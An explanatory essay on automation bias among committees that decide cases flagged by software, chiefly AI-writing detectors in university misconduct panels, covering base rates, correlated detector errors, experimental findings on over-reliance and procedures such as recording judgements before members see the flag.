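# Automation bias in committees that decide on an algorithm's flag

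## What a flag is and how much it proves

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting contradictory information. The report cites evidence of this bias in aviation, task monitoring and, with newer AI tools, medical diagnosis. But many decisions about people's lives are made by committees, such as hiring panels, police review teams and academic misconduct boards, whose members must settle a case together. Such a committee now often meets because software has singled someone out.

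One example appears in *AI and academic misconduct*, a collection of case summaries from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales. An institution accused a student with autism of including large sections of AI-generated text in an essay, and its evidence included a report from AI detection software. The student denied it and sent in details of the essay's planning, preparation and notes, but could not attend the hearing because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement. The panel read this material, compared the essay with the student's other work, and found misconduct, and the essay received a mark of zero. On appeal, the student pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay and that everyone had agreed no AI was involved in that one. The institution rejected the appeal. After the OIA upheld the student's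 complaint, the institution reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

The software's report in this case was a flag. A flag is any output of an algorithm, whether an alert, score, ranking or match, that singles out a case or person for a decision. It may carry a prediction of how likely something is or a recommendation about what to do. "Probably AI-written" is a prediction and "refer to the misconduct panel" is a recommendation, though often the only difference between the two is a cut-off score. An override is a decision that departs from what the flag indicates or recommends, as the institution's second decision did. Some bodies also have a reasons requirement, a rule that members must justify a decision in writing, which often applies only to overrides. In this case, however, the panel had agreed with the flag, and the OIA concluded that it had not given sufficient reasons for doing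 so.

It is harder to tell whether the flag was the dominant input, meaning the one that carried the most weight in the decision. The OIA was satisfied that the panel had engaged with the substance of the essay and had not relied on the software alone. But the panel did not properly consider the student's planning and preparation, and it never shared some of the evidence behind its comparison with the earlier essays. A flag can dominate a decision even when there is other evidence, if members read all of that evidence as either support for the flag or an excuse.

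### Errors of commission and omission

Experiments with automated aids showed well before current AI tools that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong flag despite available evidence that contradicts it. If the institution's second decision was correct, its first was probably a commission error, since the student's notes were already in the file. An omission error is missing a problem, or a good case, because the system did not flag it.

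Committees seldom see their omission errors. An essay without a flag never reaches the misconduct panel, and a hiring panel that reads only the twenty top-ranked applications never sees the rest. Complaints to an ombudsman have the same gap. OIA's *Casework note* on AI and misconduct points out that its data cannot show how much AI use goes undetected. A committee that audits only the cases it has heard will therefore find commission errors but hardly any omission errors, and may conclude that the software's only fault is flagging too many cases.

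### What automation bias is not

People often confuse automation bias with algorithmic bias, which is a fault in the software. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the latter term for systematic deviations in an AI's outputs that biased data cause. Its example is a disease screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak, which in normal times may overdiagnose dengue and neglect influenza and the common cold. Automation bias is a fault in how people use an output, and it can occur even when the software treats every group alike. The autistic student's appeal claimed both that the detector was biased against one style of writing and that the institution had not properly considered the other evidence. Either claim could have been true without the other. The two biases can also make each other worse. In the paper's online study, 46 people diagnosed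 fictitious patients, and advice from a tool with unbalanced training data disrupted their ability to judge when to rely on it.

Nor is it automation bias to follow a flag that deserves to be followed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes appropriate reliance to be the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Over-reliance is following the algorithm when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. To tell these apart, an observer needs to know what people thought before they saw the advice. The scheme that von Felten and colleagues use, which they take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, covers four situations:

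| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own judgement | Incorrect self-reliance |

The table omits cases in which the first judgement and the advice agree, because the person may have followed the software or may have reached the same view unaided. For the same reason, the fact that a committee upheld 95 of its last 100 flags does not show whether it has automation bias. To find out, the committee would need a record of members' views from before they saw the flag. Requiring members to write down those views is a form of cognitive forcing, the general name for procedures that make people think for themselves.

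Complacency is a different failing, in which a person monitoring a machine stops paying attention. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. Usage varies, and the paper counts falling vigilance as part of automation bias. The distinction is still useful for committees, because a misconduct panel reads a file and holds a meeting rather than watching a process for hours. Its members may read every page carefully and still treat the student's drafts as a cover story. They need to know how much the flag proves, and telling them to stay alert would do little good.

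### From a flag to a probability

The committee can use three numbers to work out a flag's positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that truly have the property the flag is meant to detect. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the property. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that the software flags. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that the software flags.

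The rule that connects them is Bayes' rule. In words: take the number of true flags and divide it by the number of all flags, true and false together. As a formula, with b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate:

positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, 50 of them are AI-written, and the detector flags 80% of those 50. That makes 40 true flags. The other 950 essays are human-written, and a false positive rate of 1% adds 9.5 false flags. So 40 of the 49.5 flags, or 81%, are correct. The table shows what happens when one number changes. The figures are illustrative, since the error rates of real detectors vary widely.

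| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |
| 50 | 4% | 40 | 38 | 51% |
| 10 | 1% | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |

If the false positive rate rises by three percentage points, a fairly strong flag becomes one that is right only about half the time. The flag is even weaker if fewer of the essays are AI-written, even though the detector is the same.

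OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the institution and refers to findings on the balance of probability, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. With the flag as the only evidence, the 51% case would just pass that test and the 45% case would fail it, although the two reports might look identical to the panel. Even at 81%, a panel that upheld every flag would punish roughly one innocent student for every four who had used AI. Under the *Casework note*, however, institutions should consider a range of evidence and make sure that decision-makers understand the strengths and limitations of detection software.

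Bayes' rule is easier to use in a meeting when it is written in odds. The odds that a flagged essay is AI-written equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. With 50 AI-written essays in 1,000, the starting odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A detector with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate multiplies them by 80, giving 80 to 19, or 81%, as in the table. With a 4% false positive rate, the multiplier is 20 and the odds are 20 to 19. The detector determines only the multiplier, and no vendor can supply the starting odds because they depend on the students.

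The effect can be much larger than in the table. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. Its flags are right about 16% of the time if 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% of the time if half are. People go wrong by confusing the share of AI-written essays that get flagged with the share of flagged essays that are AI-written. Physicians make the same mistake with mammograms. In the standard example, given by Von Felten and colleagues, 1% of women have breast cancer, and the test has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease, yet physicians asked for that figure often report the sensitivity. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and some recommend using counts of cases instead of percentages to reduce it.

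Institutions can also neglect base rates. Kahn and colleagues describe how faulty accounting software, which was not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran branches for the UK Post Office. Those who used the software's figures accepted them despite substantial contrary evidence. They favored the explanation that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud, which was improbable before anyone examined the accounts.

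Many detectors report a percentage, such as "98% AI-generated". Schnell lists several things this number might be other than the positive predictive value: a model's internal score on a new scale, a rank within some reference collection, the estimated fraction of sentences that resemble AI text, or a measure of similarity. Even a true probability would have some base rate built into it, perhaps from a test collection in which half the texts were AI-written.

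According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a detector's single score does not distinguish fully AI-generated prose from AI-assisted prose. An institution that allows AI for grammar but forbids it for drafting needs that distinction. Schnell sets out the steps from a flag to a finding: resemblance to AI text, an AI source, an act by this student, and a breach of the rules. Each step needs its own evidence. The 81% in the table is only the probability that the text came from AI. The probability of a breach is lower, because some of those students may have used AI in ways the rules permit.

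### Counting the same evidence twice

Panels rarely stop at one flag. Someone runs the essay through another detector, interviews the student or checks the references, and the new result seems to settle the matter, as it sometimes does. Under the odds rule, the committee can multiply the odds again for each new piece of evidence, but only if that evidence is independent of the flag, meaning that the new test is no more likely to be wrong about a wrongly flagged essay than about any other human-written one.

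The second row of the table has 40 true flags and 38 false ones. If all 78 essays go through another detector with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, it will flag on average 32 of the 40 AI-written essays and 1.5 of the 38 human-written ones. An essay with both flags is then AI-written about 95% of the time. If the second detector is in effect a copy of the first, it will flag all 78 again, and the figure stays at 51%. The panel sees two matching reports in either case, so it can double count the evidence by treating a copy's report as independent confirmation.

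Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, faced this problem when they combined detectors to estimate how much of the web is AI-written. They kept two detectors of different kinds: a classifier trained on labelled examples, and a tool that measures how predictable a text is to a language model. On 1.77 million English-language pages from before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be false, both tools flagged 5,278 of the same pages. Chance alone would have produced 5,422, so their false flags were close to independent. They left out a commercial detector from the classifier's developer because it "would count the same evidence twice". The overlap they measured between those two products, however, was in the AI-written texts that both missed. On a sample of 20,100 older pages, the commercial detector flagged only two, and the classifier flagged neither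 of them. A common developer is therefore a reason to check whether false flags coincide, though they may not.

Schnell describes a 2023 test in which AI detectors clearly shared errors. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers, and all seven wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, but if the errors had been independent, all seven detectors would have agreed on no more than about three essays. The 18 essays had unusually predictable wording, and several early detectors used predictability, directly or indirectly, as a sign of AI. Seven flags on such an essay therefore amount to little more than one measurement of its wording. Detectors have changed since 2023, but any set of tools that relies on a shared signal can fail in the same way.

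Repeated flags on one student raise the same difficulty, because software that wrongly flags a student's style will keep flagging it. A panel might then mistake those errors for a pattern of cheating. The autistic student in the case above was right to argue that an earlier false flag should have lowered the weight of the next one.

Evidence that people gather because of a flag is harder to judge, since it may be good evidence. In another case from the collection, which OIA published in July 2025, an institution called an international student to a viva (an oral examination) after Turnitin, a widely used checking service, had indicated a high percentage of AI-generated content. The institution later said that the student had admitted in the viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase. The transcript contained no such admission. The student had said that they used Google to find synonyms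 because English was not their first language. The panel had interpreted a harmless remark as a confession, and it is hard to imagine it doing so without the flag. The institution had also not considered the notes and drafts that its own procedures called for. A viva is independent evidence to the extent that honest and dishonest students perform differently in it, and that the examiners would understand the same answers in the same way if they had never seen the software's report.

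False references are stronger evidence, because a reference that does not exist has little to do with prose style. OIA describes a postgraduate whose flagged essay contained some, and whose institution treated them as a strong indication of AI. The student blamed poor record-keeping across many sources, and supplied the correct sources along with earlier versions of the essay. OIA was concerned that the institution had not shown how it engaged with this material, and the institution agreed to reconsider the case. How much the references proved depends on how often honest students garble them, and a panel that checks references only in flagged essays will never find that out. For anything found after a flag, members can ask how often they would have found the same thing among honest people whom the software had wrongly flagged.

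### What to settle before the first case

A detector's false positive rate depends on the text it is tested on. Visokay and colleagues set their classifier to a 1% false positive rate on a standard collection of human writing. On older web pages, the rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual pages. Web pages are not essays, but the increase from 1% to 4.5% is slightly larger than the difference between the first two rows of the table. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional language editing, using 13 detectors. Editing lowered the AI score on some detectors and raised it on others. The committee should ask for figures on writing like that of its own students, with similar subjects, first languages and essay lengths. Until it has them, it should treat a vendor's overall figure as a best case.

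A detector produces a score, and somebody chooses the cut-off above which that score becomes a flag. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that one detector's false positive rate on a public benchmark fell from 47.3% to 1.7% as the cut-off rose from 0.25 to 0.95. A higher cut-off also lets more AI-written text through. Where a detector gives labels, choosing which ones count as a flag sets a threshold too. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), one commercial detector's false positive rate rose tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and counted "mixed" texts as AI use. The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of essays a student hands in. At a 1% false positive rate, a student who hands in ten essays has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. If they are not, the false flags fall repeatedly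 on the same few students.

The share of essays that the software flags can't be used as the base rate, which is the share that are AI-written, because some flags are false. A committee can estimate the base rate from the flagged share only if it has the error rates right. Suppose that the detector flags 49.5 essays in 1,000 and catches 80% of AI-written ones. If its false positive rate is 1%, about 50 of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, as in the first row of the table. If the rate is really 4%, only 12 or 13 are AI-written, and four flags in five are false. An institution can measure the false positive rate by running the detector over essays that students submitted before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which is how the admissions study checked its detectors. Measuring the sensitivity, the share of AI-written essays that the detector catches, requires texts known to be AI-written.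 If the committee has to guess a figure, it can do the calculation with a low value and a high one and see whether its decision would change.

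## What experiments show about over-weighting automated advice

People can know that an automated aid makes mistakes, have better evidence on the same screen, and still follow the aid when it is wrong. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, describes an early experiment that demonstrates this. The technology is dated. The students used a 486 personal computer, and the "automation" was a box that displayed scripted messages. But the experimenters controlled every event and error, which nobody can do with a real misconduct panel, where the truth may never be known.

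Eighty undergraduates each worked alone in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The eight trials included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction at another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

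| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row counts omission errors and the next one commission errors. Only one person with the aid made no commission errors, and 23% made all six. (The text of the NASA report also gives 65% accuracy on the unannounced events, but 2.44 misses out of six works out at 59%.)

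The aid still improved overall accuracy. Its correct announcements added about eleven correct responses per person, and its failures removed about six. An institution that checked only overall accuracy would have approved of the aid and missed the new errors. The aid alone was right about 88 of the 100 events, and the people using it scored 88.67, so they added almost nothing to its accuracy even though they also had instruments that were never wrong.

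The students' answers to a questionnaire suggest that people can over-rely on an aid without trusting it too much. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students guessed 81% on average. When it gave instructions, 94% were correct, but they guessed 82%. They also knew that the gauges were perfect, yet they followed the aid in about two-thirds of the cases where the two conflicted. A panel chair who reminds everyone that the detector "isn't always right" may be telling members something they already believe.

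The students filled in the questionnaire after the last trial, so some may have lowered their opinion of the aid once they noticed its mistakes. It is also unclear whether those who trusted it more made more errors. According to the report's text they made fewer, but the correlations in its table suggest they made more. The results on responsibility were clearer. The more students agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task, the more commission errors they made (a correlation of 0.66). The students with the aid don't seem to have put the saved effort to any use. Their joystick tracking was no better than that of the students without one, and they found the work just as hard.

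### Not looking and not believing

Commission errors have two rival explanations. One, which Skitka calls short-circuited analysis, is that people act on the computer's instruction without checking the gauges. The other, discounting, is that people read the gauges but give them less weight because the computer disagrees. If committee members fail to look, whoever prepares their papers should be able to solve much of the problem by putting a student's drafts next to the detector's report, but members who discount will read the drafts and dismiss them.

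Skitka tested this with a written scenario, so participants did not have to check the instruments themselves. Seventy students read that they were flying a twin-engined aircraft and had heard a bang. The onboard computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student then chose between the engines 18 times, with the reliability of both sources stated each time. The computer and the gauges were each right 90%, 80% or 50% of the time, and the 18 choices covered every combination of these rates with an airport either near or far away.

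The average preference for automation disappeared, with a mean of 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference. Skitka concludes that the simulator errors came from a failure to check, because discounting should have shown up here too.

The average conceals a split in the scores, which bunched around −0.33 and +0.33, with fewer people in the middle. In six of the 18 choices the two sources were equally reliable, so someone who followed the better source whenever there was one and chose the computer in every tie would score +0.33. The peaks are therefore what one would expect if many students had a favorite source and used it mainly to break ties. In a committee, such a preference would only mildly bias clear cases but would decide close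 ones, which are the cases committees tend to get.

Two more scenarios showed a different bias. In the simulator, the aid had always recommended acting, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing, so the students might have been favoring action over inaction. Skitka gave 69 students a scenario in which a car's computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and 61 students a scenario with a similar conflict in a nuclear reactor. For half of each group the computer indicated a problem, and for the other half the gauges did. Again, the students showed no average preference for automation, but they tended to follow whichever source indicated a need to act. In the reactor scenario, they followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges indicated one. This tendency was strongest when a missed fault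 could release radioactivity. It disappeared in the car scenario when stopping meant getting out in a dangerous neighborhood.

A flag is nearly always a reason to act, and the evidence against it is usually a reason to leave someone alone. A committee's apparent deference to software may therefore be partly a readiness to act on any alarm. If so, a colleague's written accusation could have much the same effect as a detector's score.

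The scenarios support the first explanation fairly well for the simulator. The students there already knew that the gauges were perfect, so it is hard to see why anyone who had read them would have sided with the aid. The support is weaker for committees, because the scenarios also removed the work of judging how reliable the other evidence was. Committee members are not told that a student's drafts are 80% reliable. They have to interpret the drafts themselves, and the flag can influence how they do it.

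Medicine offers a closer parallel, since a doctor reading a scan has the evidence in plain view. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments, one of which had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong, although they had opened the images. In another experiment, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it came from an AI but relied on it anyway, much as Skitka's students followed an aid they underrated. Both explanations probably hold, in different conditions. When the contrary evidence is easy to read and its reliability is known, the main risk is that people don't look at it, but they can examine evidence that needs interpretation, like the viva transcript in the OIA case, and still give it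 too little weight.

### Appreciation and aversion

If people had a general weakness for automated advice, they would follow it more than the same advice from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that members of the public often do. Their measure, weight on advice, is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance they could have moved:

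weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164). Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, against 30% for those who believed it came from other people. The pattern held for forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive (38% against 26%). The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result on attraction, and on average the academics expected the opposite.

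Algorithm appreciation is different from automation bias, however. The advice was good, and people who followed it became more accurate, but they still gave it too little weight. People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still prefer their own judgment to both. In a further experiment with 671 people, some learned that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 others. By the researchers' standard, they should have replaced their own guess with the algorithm's, but they moved 34% of the way toward it.

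The academics who expected the opposite result had in mind the well-known finding of algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015. After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, people were less willing to use it, even when it beat the human alternative, and they were more forgiving of their own mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that the two findings are compatible, because participants in the 2015 experiments preferred the algorithm or were indifferent before they saw any errors. When Logg and colleagues reused materials from one of those experiments without showing any past performance, 66% of people chose to have their bonus depend on the algorithm's estimate rather than their own, and 88% chose it over another participant's.

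How much weight people give an algorithm's advice therefore depends on whether they find out about its errors. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the model was right, but a hiring panel never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, and a misconduct panel seldom gets proof either way. Until an error becomes public, such committees are like people who have not yet seen the algorithm fail. Once one does, members may start to distrust all its flags, including the correct ones.

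### Following advice selectively

In the experiments closest to committee work, participants acted as members of a Dutch school board. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave each participant a table of three teachers and asked which one should not have their contract renewed. For each teacher, the table showed a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had, but all read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two kinds of evidence always conflicted.

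In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from the algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In a repeat with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Around four in five participants followed the written evaluation instead. If the 95% figure is taken at face value, many of them may have relied too little on the score.

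This does not show that automation bias is a myth, and the two sets of results agree better than they first appear to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human expert, whereas Skitka compared an aid with no aid. If people give too much weight to both algorithms and human experts, only Skitka's kind of comparison would reveal it. The Dutch participants, like the students in the airplane scenario, also saw the score and the contrary evidence side by side in one small table, and neither group preferred automation on average.

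The second Dutch study also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a common Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when the name was Moroccan, against 8.6% when it was Dutch. This evidence is thin because the difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only on a one-sided test, which the researchers justified by having predicted the direction. The effect was also not specific to algorithms. When the scores came from consultants, 12.9% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 6.2% the one with the Dutch name, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% when the scores came from the algorithm. The contrast between the two sources may itself be due to chance.

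The third study, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, did not find the same pattern. They were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher when the teacher had a Moroccan name. Their odds of following the algorithm were also roughly half their odds of following the consultants. Shortly before the survey, in January 2021, the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud. The authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc believe the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination and to flawed software. That is plausible, because the aversion to the algorithm's score was not statistically detectable among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms.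 But the third study differed from the second in its participants as well as its timing, so it cannot separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of being a civil servant.

Records of real decisions give some support to the idea of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of pretrial hearings in Kentucky by Stevenson (2018), in which judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for white defendants and to override a similar score for Black defendants. A committee with this habit could have a healthy overall override rate, and its members would appear to be exercising independent judgement. Reviewers would need to break the overrides down by group to see who benefited.

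Romeo and Conti discuss two other experiments with similar results, one with 124 police officers and one on mental health diagnoses with 114 participants. In both, people accepted recommendations that matched their own view and doubted the rest. This is confirmation bias, which doesn't require any special deference to machines. Romeo and Conti reply that such findings don't account for people like the radiologists who relied on advice they rated poorly, and that mental health practitioners tend to be unusually wary of AI. The reply has some merit, but their review is skewed because it included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance. It is therefore much more useful for learning what makes the problem worse than for estimating how common it is.

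### Who is most at risk, and when

Experience only partly protects decision-makers from accepting a bad flag, though many institutions assume that experienced people will catch one. Romeo and Conti regard professional experience as the most important protection. In the mammogram study, accuracy when the AI was wrong fell to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, against 46% among the most experienced. Experience reduced commission errors but made little difference to omission errors. In another experiment, 30 physicians read electrocardiograms with automated diagnoses. When the software offered only one diagnosis, it was incorrect half the time. Wrong diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians.

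Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation and forecasting tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 professionals in American national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who had received the algorithm's advice. Experience seems to make people rely more on their own judgement in general, which helps only when the flag is wrong.

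In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier images, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

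The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told that testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%). For the public, the two rates were almost the same. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group, which fits the Dutch results.

The cadets were better at the task than the public, so their training may not explain the difference in results. Kahn and colleagues lean towards training as the explanation but concede that they cannot prove it. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, in a choice between two options. People who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores helps, but it can't make such different groups equivalent. The surveys also took place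 in 2022 and 2025, and the public's experience of AI changed a great deal in between. The design could not detect omission errors.

According to the paper, both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same high rate, 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are doubtful because of how the trials seem to have been counted. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and they count 516 such trials for cadets. But 236 cadets with five easier trials each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce only about 524 trials with AI advice in total. The count therefore seems to include nearly all of them, even those where the AI agreed with the person. If so, many of the "rejections" came from people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. This problem does not affect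 the comparison of wrong switches, but it may undermine the claim that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

Knowing about AI is a less certain protection than knowing the subject. Romeo and Conti describe the 9,000-person experiment from which the West Point study drew its public sample. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, those with almost none tended to avoid it, and those with the most were best calibrated. A short briefing on AI might therefore lead a wary committee member to rely on it too much. In the West Point study, however, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for group membership.

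The evidence on workload is more consistent. Romeo and Conti found, across several kinds of task, that people over-rely on automated advice more when they have a lot to do and when the advice is hard to verify. Time pressure usually makes this worse too, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, notes that results are mixed. For a committee, verification is probably the larger problem. A member can check a suspicious reference in a minute, but has no practical way to check a detector's score of "98% AI" for a paragraph. Romeo and Conti also conclude that risk has no clear effect on automation bias, and in one experiment people in the high-risk condition trusted an unreliable alarm system more.

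Romeo and Conti find no good evidence that accountability, usually the first remedy institutions try, reduces automation bias. They rely mainly on an experiment in which 93 people selected job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Stressing the participants' responsibility for the decision did not make them check the recommendations more thoroughly. Telling them that the system could make errors did make them check more, and those who checked more made better decisions. This is one small study of one kind of accountability, and telling people they are responsible is a much weaker measure than making them defend a decision to someone who has read the file. Bengio and colleagues, however, list accountability among the factors that automation bias varies with. They also cite an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if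 correcting them took extra effort, or if they already had a favorable view of AI.

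## Choosing when and in what form members see the flag

Whoever prepares a committee's papers decides when and how its members see the flag, unless the software's designer has already done so. RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, shows officials its rating first and gives them buttons to confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners rated high-risk reoffend. The 3.2% seems to cover every rating, including the low ones, so the two figures together are weaker evidence of automation bias than they first appear. But the screen does not require officials to form their own view of the prisoner, and it does not show them the 18% figure.

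### Which members see it

The most radical choice is to hide the flag from everyone who decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this using more than 41,000 human decisions from earlier studies, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. In all ten datasets, separate judgement beat the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice before deciding. The average gain was about 4.5 percentage points, and the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

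The gain came mostly from correct advice that people would otherwise have ignored. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while independent tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice did better, keeping their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Separate judgement still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

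This rule would work badly for a committee that hears only flagged cases. The flag already counts as a vote against every student, so one member's agreement is enough for a finding, and a student is cleared only if both members independently say no. If each member would wrongly find against 10% of honest students, the rule would lead to findings against 19% of the honest students who were flagged. Berger and colleagues' averages also suggest that the procedure stops helping when the AI is right in fewer than about 53% of cases. With a 4% false positive rate, the essay detector in the earlier example was right in 51% of the cases it flagged. A committee can still have its members judge separately without counting the flag as a vote.

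Hiding the flag permanently also deprives members of useful information. In experiments on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and let people decide the uncertain ones after seeing its prediction. Few institutions would let software make a finding of misconduct, but this result is a reason to let members see the flag at some point.

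As a middle course, the secretary can see the flag at the start and the members can see it later. Members of a misconduct panel will usually guess that software or a suspicious marker sent them the case, so the secretary can hide only the score and the details. Even that fails if the case papers reveal them, for example if the examiner in a viva transcript keeps returning to "the AI sections". The flag has leaked if members' first notes already use the software's vocabulary.

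### Judging first

Cognitive forcing began in medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples, along with a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to decisions that people make with AI. A committee could use it as follows:

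1. The secretary removes the flag from the case file, along with any document that quotes it.
2. Each member reads the file alone.
3. Each member writes down a provisional decision, how sure they are and which evidence it rests on, and sends this to the secretary in confidence.
4. The secretary releases the flag together with its error rates.
5. Each member writes a second decision and, if it differs from the first, what changed their mind.
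6. The secretary keeps both versions.

Step 3, recording a judgement before seeing the flag, matters most, and reading the file first does not replace it. In Agudo and colleagues' two experiments, everyone read witness testimony about a crime before an AI rated the defendant's probability of guilt. Some people recorded their own judgement before they saw the rating, and others did so only after they had seen the rating and confirmed or changed it. Wrong ratings reduced accuracy more among those who saw them before recording a judgement. Moving the detector's report to the back of the file is therefore not enough if members can still read it before they record a judgement.

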